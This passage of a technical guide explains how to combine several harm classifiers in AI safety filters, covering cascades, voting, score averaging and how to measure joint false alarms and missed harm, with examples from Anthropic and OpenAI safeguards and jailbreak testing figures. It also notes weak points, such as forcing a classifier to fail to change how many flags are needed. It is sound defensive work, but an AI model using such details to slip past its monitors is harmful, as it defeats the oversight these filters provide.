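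The recall target may also make the precision target unreachable. Even with independent false alarms, the 99/96 split has a precision of 40%. Tightening the last stage until precision reaches 90% would lower joint recall to about 83%. If missing about 170 of 1,000 harmful requests is unacceptable, the builder needs a better last stage or human review of its flags.

### Anthropic's first cascade

Cunningham and colleagues built their first cascade mainly to reduce compute. An exchange classifier had made the system harder to jailbreak but used 50% more compute than the previous generation of safeguards. In the cascade, a small classifier screened every exchange and sent about 10% of traffic to a larger one, which used roughly three times as much compute.

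They set the first, smaller classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of harmful examples from internal testing. They set the larger classifier's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, if it worked alone. Setting the last stage's threshold this way loses little recall when the stage before it misses almost nothing.

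The first stage accounted for about 77% of the total compute. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit per exchange, the smaller one uses about 0.33 on every exchange, and the larger one adds an average of 0.1 because it runs on only 10% of them, for a total of 0.43. Sending on 5% of traffic instead of 10% would have reduced the total by only about 12%, so a large saving required a first stage that used less compute.

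The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A more efficient second-stage classifier by itself gave a threefold reduction, so the cascade and other changes together gave a further reduction of about 1.8 times. The formula predicts about 2.3 times for the cascade alone, so it somewhat overestimates the saving.

Adding the loose first stage did not noticeably weaken the system. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to look for jailbreaks, and counted those that got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found five in 569,000 attempts against the cascade and two in 226,000 against the single exchange classifier, almost the same rate. With so few successes, the true rates could differ a lot. Expert testers outside the paid programme also found jailbreaks that worked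 across many questions.

### Anthropic's production system

The production version replaced the small first-stage classifier with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which needs almost no extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier in the trial alongside the working product, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The system used about an eighth as much computation as the first cascade and a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to computation when it protects Claude Opus 4. Because the external classifier now accounts for nearly all of the filter's computation, halving the traffic sent to it would nearly halve the total.

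The second step is not a separate vote by the external classifier. The system calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

and compares the result with a threshold. The scores are logits, logarithms of the odds of harm, so a score of 0 means even odds and a positive score means that harm is more likely than not. An exchange has to pass two tests before the system flags it, a high enough probe score and a high enough final score, but the probe contributes to both.

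For example, suppose the final threshold is 0. The probe gives an exchange a 98% chance of being harmful, a logit of about 4, while the external classifier gives it 1%, a logit of about −4.6. The final score is 0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 4.6, or about 0.13, so the system flags the exchange. A rule requiring both logits to exceed 0 would not flag it.

A very confident mistake by the probe can therefore survive the second step. An advantage over a strict vote is that a strong score from the external classifier can make up for a moderate one from the probe, as long as the probe's score was high enough to send the exchange on. But because both steps use the probe's score, their joint false-alarm rate can't be calculated by multiplying their separate rates, even if the probe and the external classifier err independently.

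### Why a refusal rate gives no precision

Cunningham and colleagues report that the first cascade refused 0.036% of production traffic and the production system 0.05%. These percentages are shares of all requests, harmful and harmless together. With base rate *b*, recall *R* and false-alarm rate *F*,

refusal rate = *bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*.

How many of the production system's 5,000 refusals per 10 million requests are correct depends on how many requests are harmful. With recall at 95%:

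| Harmful requests in 10 million | True detections | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 4,905 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 4,050 | 19% |
| 4,000 | 3,800 | 1,200 | 76% |

When nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate can't be much above the refusal rate of 0.05%. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, which would be a false-alarm rate. The two rates are nearly equal if harmful requests are rare enough, as in the first row, but in the last row the false-alarm rate is only 0.012%.

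For the same reason, the first cascade's lower refusal rate doesn't mean it is more precise. The production system refuses about 1,400 more requests in every 10 million, which could be false alarms, harmful requests or a mix of both. The production system also had a lower rate of successful jailbreaks, one in about 198,000 attempts, so it may have caught more harm, although a single success is weak evidence.

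The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals from the original system, which had a refusal rate of 0.38%. The drop is about a third from the previous-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues tested for comparison, which refused 0.073% of production traffic.

### OpenAI's topic classifiers and safety reasoner

OpenAI checks a conversation's subject in the first stage and judges harm in the second. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes fast classifiers that check whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If any of them flags it, the conversation goes to a safety reasoner, a language model that decides which threat category, if any, the reply belongs to and blocks high-risk replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same two stages.

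For the larger GPT-5.6 models and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs an updated version of its older topic classifiers together with ones that read the model's activations. If any of them flags a conversation, it goes to the safety reasoner, which must agree before the system blocks anything. If each of two topic classifiers missed 2% of harmful conversations and their misses were independent, only 0.04% would escape both, but 2% would still escape if they missed the same ones. Letting any one classifier flag a conversation is therefore another way to loosen the first stage. It adds traffic for the safety reasoner, but a harmless biology question that reaches the reasoner can still get an answer.

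These models also have activation classifiers that detect signs of harmful content during a reply. When one flags, the system pauses the text shown to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. If it is, the reply stops. Otherwise, it continues. When the second check corrects a false alarm, the only effect on the user is a short wait.

OpenAI measured how much harmful content the two-level system catches, using a deliberately difficult mix of borderline production cases, conversations from its investigations and synthetic examples.

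| | Prompts | Replies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

Overall recall is higher than recall on prompts or replies alone, presumably because the system counts a conversation as caught if it flags either one. If that is right and the three figures cover the same conversations, the misses on prompts and replies in cybersecurity overlap almost completely. Checking only replies would miss 20.2% of the harmful conversations, and checking prompts as well lowers this only to 19.4%. If the misses were independent, checking both would miss about 5%. In biology, the system missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.3% expected if the misses were independent.

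A builder should record the misses at each stage separately, because the overall recall doesn't show which stage caused them. Each stage must have caught at least 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases, since joint recall can't exceed either stage's own. If the topic classifiers missed most of the rest, the remedy is to loosen them, which would mainly require more computing. If the safety reasoner judged those cases harmless, loosening it would block more legitimate work.

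OpenAI reports no false-alarm rate or precision alongside these recalls. It says its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. It also says these safeguards can inconvenience harmless users, who may retry on a less capable model. A count of blocks, like a refusal rate, includes both true detections and false alarms.

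SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested the whole system, including the model's own refusals, with biology requests that it should refuse and others that it should answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the harmful requests and 4.7% of the harmless ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% and about 1%. GPT-6 Astra had higher recall, but its ratio of recall to false-alarm rate was about 18, compared with about 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the same mix of requests, a refusal by GPT-6 Astra is therefore less likely to be correct.

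## Compare unanimity with other ways of combining classifiers

Raising a single classifier's threshold usually makes it more precise, because it then flags only the requests that look most dangerous. A rise in precision after adding a second classifier is therefore weak evidence that the second one was worth adding. A fair comparison sets every option to the same false-alarm rate and compares recall, or to the same recall and compares false-alarm rates. In such comparisons, unanimity can do much better than a single classifier, but averaging the classifiers' scores often does better still.

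### When a strong test does better alone

Daugman imagines two independent identity tests. The weaker one is wrong 1% of the time, for impostors and genuine users alike, and the stronger one 0.1% of the time. In 100,000 attempts by impostors and 100,000 by genuine users, the weaker test makes 2,000 mistakes and the stronger makes 200. If people must pass both tests, the pair accepts one impostor but rejects 1,099 genuine users. That is 1,100 mistakes, five and a half times as many as the stronger test makes alone. Accepting anyone who passes either test also gives 1,100 mistakes, but it accepts 1,099 impostors and rejects one genuine user.

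This result depends on counting both kinds of error equally and on half the people being impostors. In a filter, harmless requests correspond to the impostors, and they far outnumber harmful ones. Here is what Daugman's two tests would do with the running example's traffic.

| | Misses | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger classifier alone | 1 | 9,999 | 10,000 |
| Both must flag | 11 | 100 | 111 |

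The pair now makes 90 times fewer errors than the stronger classifier alone. This comparison isn't fair either, because a stricter threshold would also have removed most of the stronger classifier's false alarms. If its scores follow bell curves, a threshold strict enough to limit it to 100 false alarms makes it miss 28 harmful requests, compared with 11 for the pair. The weaker classifier still helps, but by much less than it appears to in the table.

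Daugman's result also depends on leaving the thresholds unchanged. Suppose we loosen the weaker test until it rejects only 0.05% of genuine users. If scores follow a bell curve, it then accepts 8.7% of impostors, and the pair makes about 159 mistakes in Daugman's balanced count, compared with 200 for the stronger test alone. Daugman agrees that the thresholds must move. He writes that the weaker test's false rejection rate must be less than twice the stronger test's error rate, but his formulas give a limit about half as high. At 0.15%, the pair would reject 250 genuine users, which is more than the stronger test's 200 total mistakes. Daugman's iris-recognition system uses a looser threshold when both eyes have to match.

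### Unanimity and averaging at the same false-alarm rate

Suppose two equally good classifiers score each request. Each classifier's scores for harmless requests follow a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. Its scores for harmful requests follow a curve of the same shape, centred on 4. The builder allows a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

A single classifier needs a threshold of 3.09 and catches 82% of harmful requests. If two classifiers must agree and their scores are independent within each class, each can flag 3.2% of harmless requests, because 0.032 × 0.032 is about 0.001. This lowers the threshold to 1.86, where each classifier catches 98.4% of harmful requests and both flag 97% of them.

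If the builder averages the two scores instead, the centres of the curves stay 4 apart, but the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.71 because independent errors partly cancel. The gap is now 5.7 standard deviations, and recall is 99.5%.

The following table adds the case where the scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each class. It also compares the rules at a fixed recall of 95%, using the 9,999,000 harmless requests from the running example.

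| | Recall, independent scores | Recall, correlated scores | False alarms at 95% recall, independent | False alarms at 95% recall, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 82% | 82% | 92,600 | 92,600 |
| Two must agree | 97% | 90.5% | 4,200 | 30,600 |
| Scores averaged | 99.5% | 94% | 300 | 14,700 |

At 95% recall with independent scores, averaging gives a precision of 76% and unanimity gives 19%, with about 14 times as many false alarms. Correlation greatly lowers the precision of both rules, but it also narrows the difference, leaving unanimity with about twice as many false alarms as averaging. A score correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a phi of only about 0.11 between the two classifiers' false alarms at the thresholds that give a joint rate of 0.1%.

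Averaging does better here because, as in Anthropic's production system, a strong score from one classifier can make up for a weaker one from the other. If a request scores 4.5 and 1.7, unanimity passes it because 1.7 is just below the threshold of 1.86. Averaging flags it because the average, 3.1, is well above that rule's threshold of 2.19. If another request scores 1.9 on both classifiers, unanimity flags it and averaging doesn't. With these bell curves, the first pair of scores is about 6,600 times as likely to come from a harmful request as from a harmless one, while the second pair is less than half as likely to come from a harmful request as from a harmless one, so unanimity flags the wrong request of the two.

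The any-flag rule does worse than unanimity at this false-alarm rate. Each classifier would have to be stricter than it would be alone, and the pair would catch 94% of harmful requests instead of 97%. Aziz, Tummala and Cristi (1997), in *Optimal data fusion strategies using multiple-sensor detection systems*, describe earlier work that found the same pattern for two sensors, with the AND rule better at low false-alarm rates and the OR rule better at high ones. For the two classifiers above, the rules are equally good at a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%, which is far too high for a filter that looks for rare harm. Aziz and colleagues add that the best rule also depends on the shape of the score distribution, so the 0.8% figure would change if the scores didn't follow bell curves.

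Extreme scores from one classifier can cause many more false alarms under averaging than under unanimity. Suppose one classifier mistakenly gives a score of 10 to an extra 1 in 1,000 harmless requests, perhaps because of an unusual text format. Averaging would flag nearly all of these, adding about 10,000 false alarms. Unanimity would flag only the 3.2% that the other classifier also flags, or about 320. Capping each score reduces the risk, but a builder has to know about such errors to choose a sensible cap.

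Voting can also do better if the builder chooses the thresholds and the voting rule together. Veeramachaneni, Osadciw and colleagues (2008), in *Decision-Level Fusion Strategies for Correlated Biometric Classifiers*, used an automated search to do this on simulated scores and a public set of biometric scores. On correlated classifiers, the resulting votes performed well against a plain average of the scores and an optimal vote with thresholds fixed in advance. Averaging is the best possible rule for the two equally good bell-curve classifiers above, but not necessarily for classifiers of unequal quality.

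### The likelihood-ratio rule

The likelihood ratio of a set of scores or votes is how often harmful requests produce that set divided by how often harmless requests do. The likelihood-ratio rule flags requests with the highest ratios first and stops when it reaches the permitted false-alarm rate. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule using the same information has a higher recall at the same false-alarm rate.

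If two classifiers have the error rates of the running example and their errors are independent, the likelihood ratio when both flag a request is 950 × 950, or about 900,000. When only one flags it, the ratio is 950 × (0.05/0.999), or about 48. When neither flags it, the ratio is about 0.0025. The builder has to decide whether a split vote is strong enough evidence to flag the request.

Whether unanimity or the any-flag rule is better depends on how common harmful requests are and how bad each kind of error is. With 1,000 harmful requests in 10 million, flagging requests with split votes would add about 210 false alarms for each extra detection, so unanimity is the best rule unless a miss is at least 210 times as bad as a false alarm. If 8% of requests were harmful, about four in five requests with split votes would be harmful, and the any-flag rule would be better for a builder who considers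 both errors equally bad. With these two classifiers, the any-flag rule becomes better for that builder once about 2% of requests are harmful.

Unanimity is harder to justify with three classifiers. The table below shows how many harmful and harmless requests would get each number of flags. One column assumes independent false alarms, and the other assumes that 1 harmless request in 10,000 sets off all three classifiers.

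| Number of flags | Harmful requests | Harmless requests, independent | Harmless requests, some set off every classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 857 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 135 | 30 | 24 |
| 1 | 7 | 29,900 | 26,900 |

If the classifiers' errors are independent, moving from unanimity to a majority vote catches 135 more harmful requests and adds 30 false alarms. Precision falls from nearly 100% to 97%, while recall rises from 86% to 99%. Unanimity is better only if a false alarm is at least 4.5 times as bad as a miss. That may be true when a flag leads to a ban, but probably not when it blocks a reply.

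*Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) proves that if two equally good sensors have fixed thresholds, no way of combining their votes can beat one sensor at the same false-alarm rate. In the running example, unanimity has a recall of 90.25% and almost no false alarms. Flagging half of the split votes at random would restore the original false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but it would raise recall only to 95%, the same as one classifier. The advantage of two agreeing classifiers in the bell-curve example therefore came entirely from loosening their thresholds. With three or more sensors, voting can produce a gain even at fixed thresholds.

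Thomopoulos and colleagues also measured how much accuracy is lost by combining votes instead of raw scores. They considered four sensors with normally distributed scores, each with a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% recall. Requiring at least two flags gave a false-alarm rate of 1.4% and a recall of 99.95%. Combining the raw scores cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and raised recall to 99.98%. They found that sending a rough confidence grade with each vote can recover most of this loss. A classifier that returns "low", "medium" or "high" may therefore be nearly as useful as one that returns an exact score.

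### Weighted votes

*Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Chair and Varshney, 1986) derives the likelihood-ratio rule for combining votes from detectors of different quality. A flag from a classifier with recall *R* and false-alarm rate *F* adds ln(*R*/*F*) to a total, and a pass adds ln((1 − *R*)/(1 − *F*)), which is negative for any useful classifier. If the total starts at the log odds that a request is harmful before any votes, it ends at the log odds given the votes. A builder who considers misses and false alarms equally bad flags the request if the total is above zero.

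In the running example, the weighted vote of the two classifiers gives the same result as requiring unanimity. The total starts at −9.21, each flag adds 6.86, and each pass subtracts 2.99. The filter acts when both classifiers flag the request, which brings the total to about 4.5, but not when only one does, which leaves it at about −5.3.

The weights matter more when the classifiers differ. Suppose the builder combines one classifier from the running example with two weaker ones that each have 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. A flag from a weaker classifier adds 4.38 to the score, and a pass subtracts 1.60.

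| Votes | Total | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and both weak classifiers flag | 6.4 | Flag |
| Strong and one weak classifier flag | 0.4 | Flag |
| Both weak classifiers flag, strong passes | −3.4 | Pass |
| Only the strong classifier flags | −5.6 | Pass |

The best rule here requires a flag from the strong classifier and at least one of the two weak ones. A majority vote would also flag a request when only the two weak classifiers flag it, and unanimity would discard a correct detection whenever one weak classifier missed the request.

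*Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the formula is optimal only if the thresholds are fixed, the votes are conditionally independent and the builder knows every classifier's error rates. Even then, it is only the best way to combine the votes, and combining the classifiers' underlying scores may do better. If all the classifiers have the same error rates, the formula reduces to counting flags, and unanimity, the majority rule and the any-flag rule differ only in the number of flags they require.

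Abdelkader and colleagues explain that sensors send votes mainly to save battery power and radio bandwidth. A filter in a data centre saves almost nothing by discarding its scores, so its builder needs a different reason to use votes.

### When votes are correlated

If some harmless requests set off all three classifiers, a split vote can be better evidence of harm than a unanimous one. In the last column of the flag-count table, 85% of requests with exactly two flags are harmful, compared with only 46% of those with three. The majority rule then has higher precision than unanimity (49% compared with 46%) as well as higher recall.

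Taken literally, the likelihood-ratio rule would flag requests with two flags before those with three. Willett, Swaszek and Blum (2000), in *The good, bad, and ugly*, found similarly strange results for detectors whose scores follow correlated bell curves. In some cases the best rule ignored one of the detectors. In others it was the exclusive-or rule, which for two detectors acts only when they disagree. Willett and colleagues call the resulting decisions "bizarre". A builder who found this pattern in a filter would do better to study the unanimously flagged requests and fix what sets off every classifier, because a rule that lets those requests through would miss 857 of the 1,000 harmful ones.

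*Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends the weighted vote to correlated classifiers. Its formula needs the correlations among every pair, triple and larger group of votes, measured separately for harmful and harmless requests. If all these correlations are zero, the formula becomes Chair and Varshney's rule. Three classifiers have four correlations in each class, and five have 26. Because false alarms are rare, a builder would need very many harmless requests to estimate most of the correlations in the harmless class.

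With two classifiers, one measurement of how often both flag the same request is enough to compare unanimity with the any-flag rule. *Optimal Fusion Rules for Label Fusion of Dependent Classification Systems* (Fitch, Oxley and Schubert Kabban) divides the measured joint rate by the rate that independence predicts, and shows that the same dependence terms predict the results of other rules. For instance, if two classifiers from the running example each raise 9,999 false alarms and share 1,009 of them, unanimity raises 1,009 and the any-flag rule raises 9,999 + 9,999 − 1,009, or 18,989.

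Fitch and colleagues count 16 possible rules for combining two yes/no votes. Only the all-must-agree rule and the any-flag rule treat the classifiers equally and never overrule a unanimous vote. Three classifiers allow 256 possible rules. Fitch and colleagues recommend comparing rules by expected harm, calculated by multiplying the frequency of each error by the harm it does and adding up the results.

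Larger panels don't remove the problem of correlation. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) describes a filter for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that an AI model reads. The filter takes votes from several layers of one model and flags the text if enough layers agree. If each layer has a false-alarm rate of at most β, *n* layers vote and the required share of flags is *q*, the combined rate is at most

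exp(−2*n*(*q* − β)²),

provided *q* is larger than β and the votes are independent. With β at 10% and *q* at one half, 22 votes are enough to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. The paper uses this bound to justify a loose threshold for each layer. It assumes that layers which aren't next to each other err roughly independently, but they all process the same text in the same model.

### Tests with language models as judges

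Experiments with language models mostly compare rules at different error rates, so they show the size of a trade-off more often than which rule is better. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) used three inexpensive models to judge whether 1,000 proofs were correct. In this study, a "flag" is a verdict that a proof is correct, and a false alarm is an incorrect proof that is judged correct.

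| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 74.4% | 91.2% |
| All three must agree | 85.5% | 77.7% |

Unanimity kept out about 1.3 wrong proofs for each correct proof it lost. Its overall agreement with the reference grades was slightly higher than that of the majority rule or the best single judge, but both differences were within the margin of error. Unanimity again had higher precision on separate proofs (86.1% compared with 77.6%). The paper recommends unanimity when false positives are costly and a majority vote when recall matters more. These results don't show that unanimity beats a majority vote among judges who each apply stricter standards.

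*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tested larger groups on 492 SQL database queries. It selected the six models out of 15 that were best at writing such queries, formed every possible committee from them, and required all members to approve a query. Single judges varied widely. Pairs and groups of three were slightly better, while groups of four and five approved few wrong queries but also fewer correct ones. The paper scores each committee by its recall minus its false-positive rate, which gives the two rates equal weight and can mislead when harm is rare. In the running example, one classifier scores 0.949 and two that must agree score 0.9025, although requiring agreement makes the filter far more precise.

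The most relevant test for a filter is in *HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which used six small language models from different families as judges, in all 20 possible groups of three. Each group judged the replies of five other models to 5,000 prompts, and a reply counted as harmful if at least two of the three judges flagged it. For comparison, Chen and colleagues ran one of the judges, Llama-3.1-8B, three times and took the majority vote of its answers.

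| Model that wrote the replies | Precision, mixed / repeated | Recall, mixed / repeated | False-alarm rate, mixed / repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 52.5% / 43.6% | 43.6% / 49.6% | 3.5% / 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 28.7% / 23.6% | 41.4% / 51.4% | 4.7% / 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 8.6% / 8.9% | 21.6% / 30.6% | 2.9% / 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.1% / 32.8% | 49.5% / 37.9% | 10.8% / 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.0% / 34.0% | 68.2% / 36.6% | 12.9% / 4.8% |

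The figures for mixed groups are medians across the 20 combinations. Chen and colleagues argue that the higher precision on the two GLM models is not just the result of flagging less, but recall fell on both, as it would with a stricter threshold. On all five models, the kind of group with the higher recall also had the higher false-alarm rate, so these results do not show that different judges are better than one judge repeated. A rough correction that assumes the scores follow a bell curve puts the mixed groups ahead on two models and behind on three.

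Averaged across groups and models, the share of harmful replies rose with the number of flags, with the largest increase between one flag and two. Unanimity would therefore have been more precise than the majority rule in this test, but would have lowered recall somewhat further. The reversal in the three-classifier example, where three flags were weaker evidence than two, did not appear in the averages. But these groups of judges had median false-alarm rates of 3% to 13%, and shared false alarms make up a larger part of the total when individual errors are rare.

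Another model, Qwen3-235B, supplied the reference labels. A second strong model agreed with it on 99 of 100 sampled replies, but only nine of those were harmful according to either model, so the check provides little evidence of how well the labels identify harm. If the reference model shares a mistake with the judges, their shared false alarm counts as a correct detection. About 8% of GLM-4-9B-Chat's replies were harmful, a far higher rate than in the running example. At a base rate of 0.01%, the mixed groups' precision would fall from 52.5% to about 0.1%.

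### When a strict vote is the better choice

Unanimity and the other voting rules work even when there are no scores to average. The judges in *HeteroGuard* returned only a 0 or a 1, some commercial classifiers return only a label, and human reviewers usually answer yes or no.

Even when every classifier gives a score, the scores may not be comparable. If one classifier's scores range from 0.4 to 0.6 and another's from 0 to 1, a plain average mostly follows the second, even if the first is more accurate. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) found a similar problem in a panel of seven safety judges, which included two classifiers, several prompted language models and one judge that gives a continuous score. Their agreement was only about 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and different types of judge disagreed systematically. To get a reliable set of examples, the researchers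 kept only replies that no judge called harmful or that at least five of the seven did. A live filter can't leave out the uncertain cases, but it can reserve its strongest response for the clear ones.

When harm is rare, a builder can put the classifiers' scores on a common scale without labels by replacing each score with the share of recent requests that scored higher. Nearly all of those requests are harmless, so about 1 in 1,000 harmless requests will score in the top 0.1% on any of the classifiers. This makes the false-alarm rates comparable, but the builder still needs labelled harmful requests to find out which classifier deserves more weight.

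A strict vote is also easier to audit than a weighted average. A reviewer can see that both scores passed their thresholds and can repeat the decision without knowing any weights. A weighted average may flag a request that one classifier scored as harmless, which is harder to explain to a banned user or a regulator. Replacing a classifier can also change the scale of its scores, and with a weighted average the builder must then refit the weights and the final threshold. Under a vote, the builder can set the new classifier's threshold separately but still needs to measure the joint false-alarm rate again.

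A voting filter needs a rule for missing verdicts. Chen and colleagues treated an unreadable answer as "safe", which under unanimity would let one failed classifier prevent any flag. If three classifiers each fail independently on 1% of requests, the filter loses about 3% of the harmful requests it would have caught. *Do Encoders Suffice?* instead left failed judges out of the count. Under unanimity, a filter that did this would keep its recall, but it would act on two flags whenever the third classifier failed. Anyone who could make a classifier fail could then choose whether the filter required two flags or three.

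## Measure joint false alarms and missed harm

Testing classifiers separately can't show how often several of them flag the same harmless request. The builder has to run them all on the same requests and count the shared false alarms. Missed harm is harder to measure because nobody has read most of the requests that the filter let through.

### Count the requests that every classifier flags

1. Collect harmless requests that the builder didn't use to train the classifiers or set their thresholds.
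2. Run every classifier on every request, at the thresholds it will have in the product, and record each verdict.
3. Count the requests that all the classifiers flag, and read each one to confirm that it is harmless.
4. Divide that count by the number of harmless requests, and compare the result with the product of the individual false-alarm rates on the same requests.

Suppose the two classifiers from the running example each flag 100 of 100,000 harmless requests. If their errors were independent, the classifiers would share 0.1 false alarms on average. If they share 10, the joint false-alarm rate is 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate expected under independence. On the running example's traffic, that means about 1,000 false alarms and a precision of 47%.

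Gorbett and colleagues split shared error in the same way, into the part that chance would produce and the part that correlation adds. In their written answers, two models both accepted 13.3% of false claims, with chance accounting for 9.3 percentage points and correlation for 4.0. In the filter example, correlation accounts for 9.9 of the 10 joint false alarms, so the builder should look for whatever sets off both classifiers.

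With three or more classifiers, the builder should record every classifier's verdict on each request, because the average pairwise correlation doesn't determine how often all of them flag the same request. That count can be far from what independence predicts. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

### How many harmless requests the test needs

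A test with no joint false alarms does not show that the rate is zero. If the true joint rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* harmless requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3/*n*.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has the side effect being studied. The table below applies it to the running example, with joint recall at 90.25%.

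| Joint rate to rule out | False alarms at that rate | Precision at that rate | Harmless requests needed if none is a joint false alarm | If one is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 47% | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 90% | 300,000 | 474,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 99% | 3 million | 4.7 million |

A test with no joint false alarms on 30,000 harmless requests only shows that precision is probably at least 47%. Confirming the 98.9% calculated with the product rule would take 3 million harmless requests, again with no joint false alarms.

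When the test does produce joint false alarms, the builder can use an exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. The upper end of a 95% interval is the rate at which a count this low or lower would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower end is the rate at which a count this high or higher would have the same chance. With no events, the upper end is about 3.7/*n*, because the interval leaves 2.5% on each side. According to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), the exact interval covers the true rate at least as often as its stated level, though it is often wider than necessary. The usual formula based on a bell curve gives an interval of zero width when the count is zero, which makes it unsuitable for testing rare errors.

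If 10 of 100,000 harmless requests are joint false alarms, the exact 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 4.8 to 18.4 per 100,000, so precision could be anywhere from 33% to 65%. The range is this wide mainly because there are only ten joint false alarms; the total size of the test set matters less.

An exact interval also can't establish independence when the test finds no joint false alarms. The interval's lower end is then zero, a limitation that *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out for rare harmful outputs. Finding none in 30,000 harmless requests is compatible with the one-in-a-million rate that independence predicts, but also with a rate nearly 100 times higher.

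The builder can estimate the joint false alarm rate without labeling every request by running both classifiers on 3 million live requests and having people read only those that both flag. In the running example, about 300 of the requests would be harmful, and both classifiers would flag 271 of them. If phi among harmless requests is 0.1, both would also flag about 300 harmless ones. Reviewers would therefore read fewer than 600 requests. The builder would then divide the number they judge harmless by 3 million, since nearly all traffic is harmless.

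These intervals assume that the requests are independent. If one teacher submits the same chemistry worksheet 200 times, both classifiers may flag all 200 copies, but the builder learns about only one request. Removing near-duplicates and taking only a few requests from each user reduces the problem, but the result is then a share of distinct requests rather than of traffic.

### Report ordinary and difficult requests separately

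Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports false-alarm rates of 1.50% on one set of harmless chemistry exam questions and 26.05% on a harder set. Larger classifiers generally had lower rates on such questions at the same robustness to attack, so the difference partly reflects the limits of the classifier.

Difficult requests also affect some classifiers more than others. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measured the share of harmful prompts that each of two text guards blocked, minus the share of harmless prompts it blocked. This gap was 87 percentage points for the first guard when the harmless prompts were ordinary and 22 when they were deliberately difficult, compared with 80 and 71 for the second. A single combined score would hide that the first guard scores better on ordinary prompts but much worse on difficult ones.

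Combining the two kinds of request in one test set can also badly distort an estimate of live precision. Suppose a test set has 90,000 ordinary harmless requests, of which both classifiers flag one, and 10,000 difficult ones, of which they flag 200. The combined joint rate is 0.2%, which would mean about 20,000 false alarms on the running example's traffic and a precision of 4%. If only 1 in 1,000 live requests is of the difficult kind, weighting the two rates by each kind's share of live traffic gives about 310 false alarms and a precision of 74%. The builder needs the ordinary set to estimate the number of false alarms and the difficult set to find out which users they will affect.

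A threshold set on one kind of text can fail on another. Alotaibi and Ahmed set a probe's threshold to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, but at that threshold the probe blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their main benchmark.

Collections of supposedly harmless text can also contain harmful items. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) measured false alarms on five public datasets, including school mathematics problems and general instructions, and found average rates of 0.04% and 0.01% on two models' replies. It calls these rates "apparent" because nobody had fully checked the datasets for unsafe content. The third step of the procedure therefore requires someone to read every joint flag.

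### Estimate precision and recall in live traffic

Once the filter is in use, the classifiers' verdicts divide traffic into groups that need different amounts of checking. The table below shows these groups for the running example with two classifiers, a phi of 0.1 between their verdicts on harmless requests, and independent misses.

| Verdicts | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Share harmful |
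|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 902.5 | 1,009 | 47% |
| Only one flags | 95 | 17,980 | 0.5% |
| Neither flags | 2.5 | 9,980,011 | 1 in 4 million |

Precision is easy to estimate. If reviewers label a random sample of 400 unanimous flags, their estimate will be within about five percentage points of the true 47%.

Calculating recall also requires an estimate of how many harmful requests the filter missed. In a random sample of 2,000 requests that only one of the two classifiers flagged, reviewers would find about 10 harmful ones. Scaling this up to all such requests gives an estimate of around 90 misses, with a 95% interval from about 40 to 170. That is precise enough to be useful, because even with 170 misses, recall would still be about 84% if no harmful request escaped both classifiers.

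Harm is much harder to measure among the requests that neither classifier flags. If reviewers label 30,000 of them and find nothing harmful, the group could still contain up to about 1,000 harmful requests, and recall could be as low as 45%. Showing that the group contains no more than 50 harmful requests would take about 600,000 labels.

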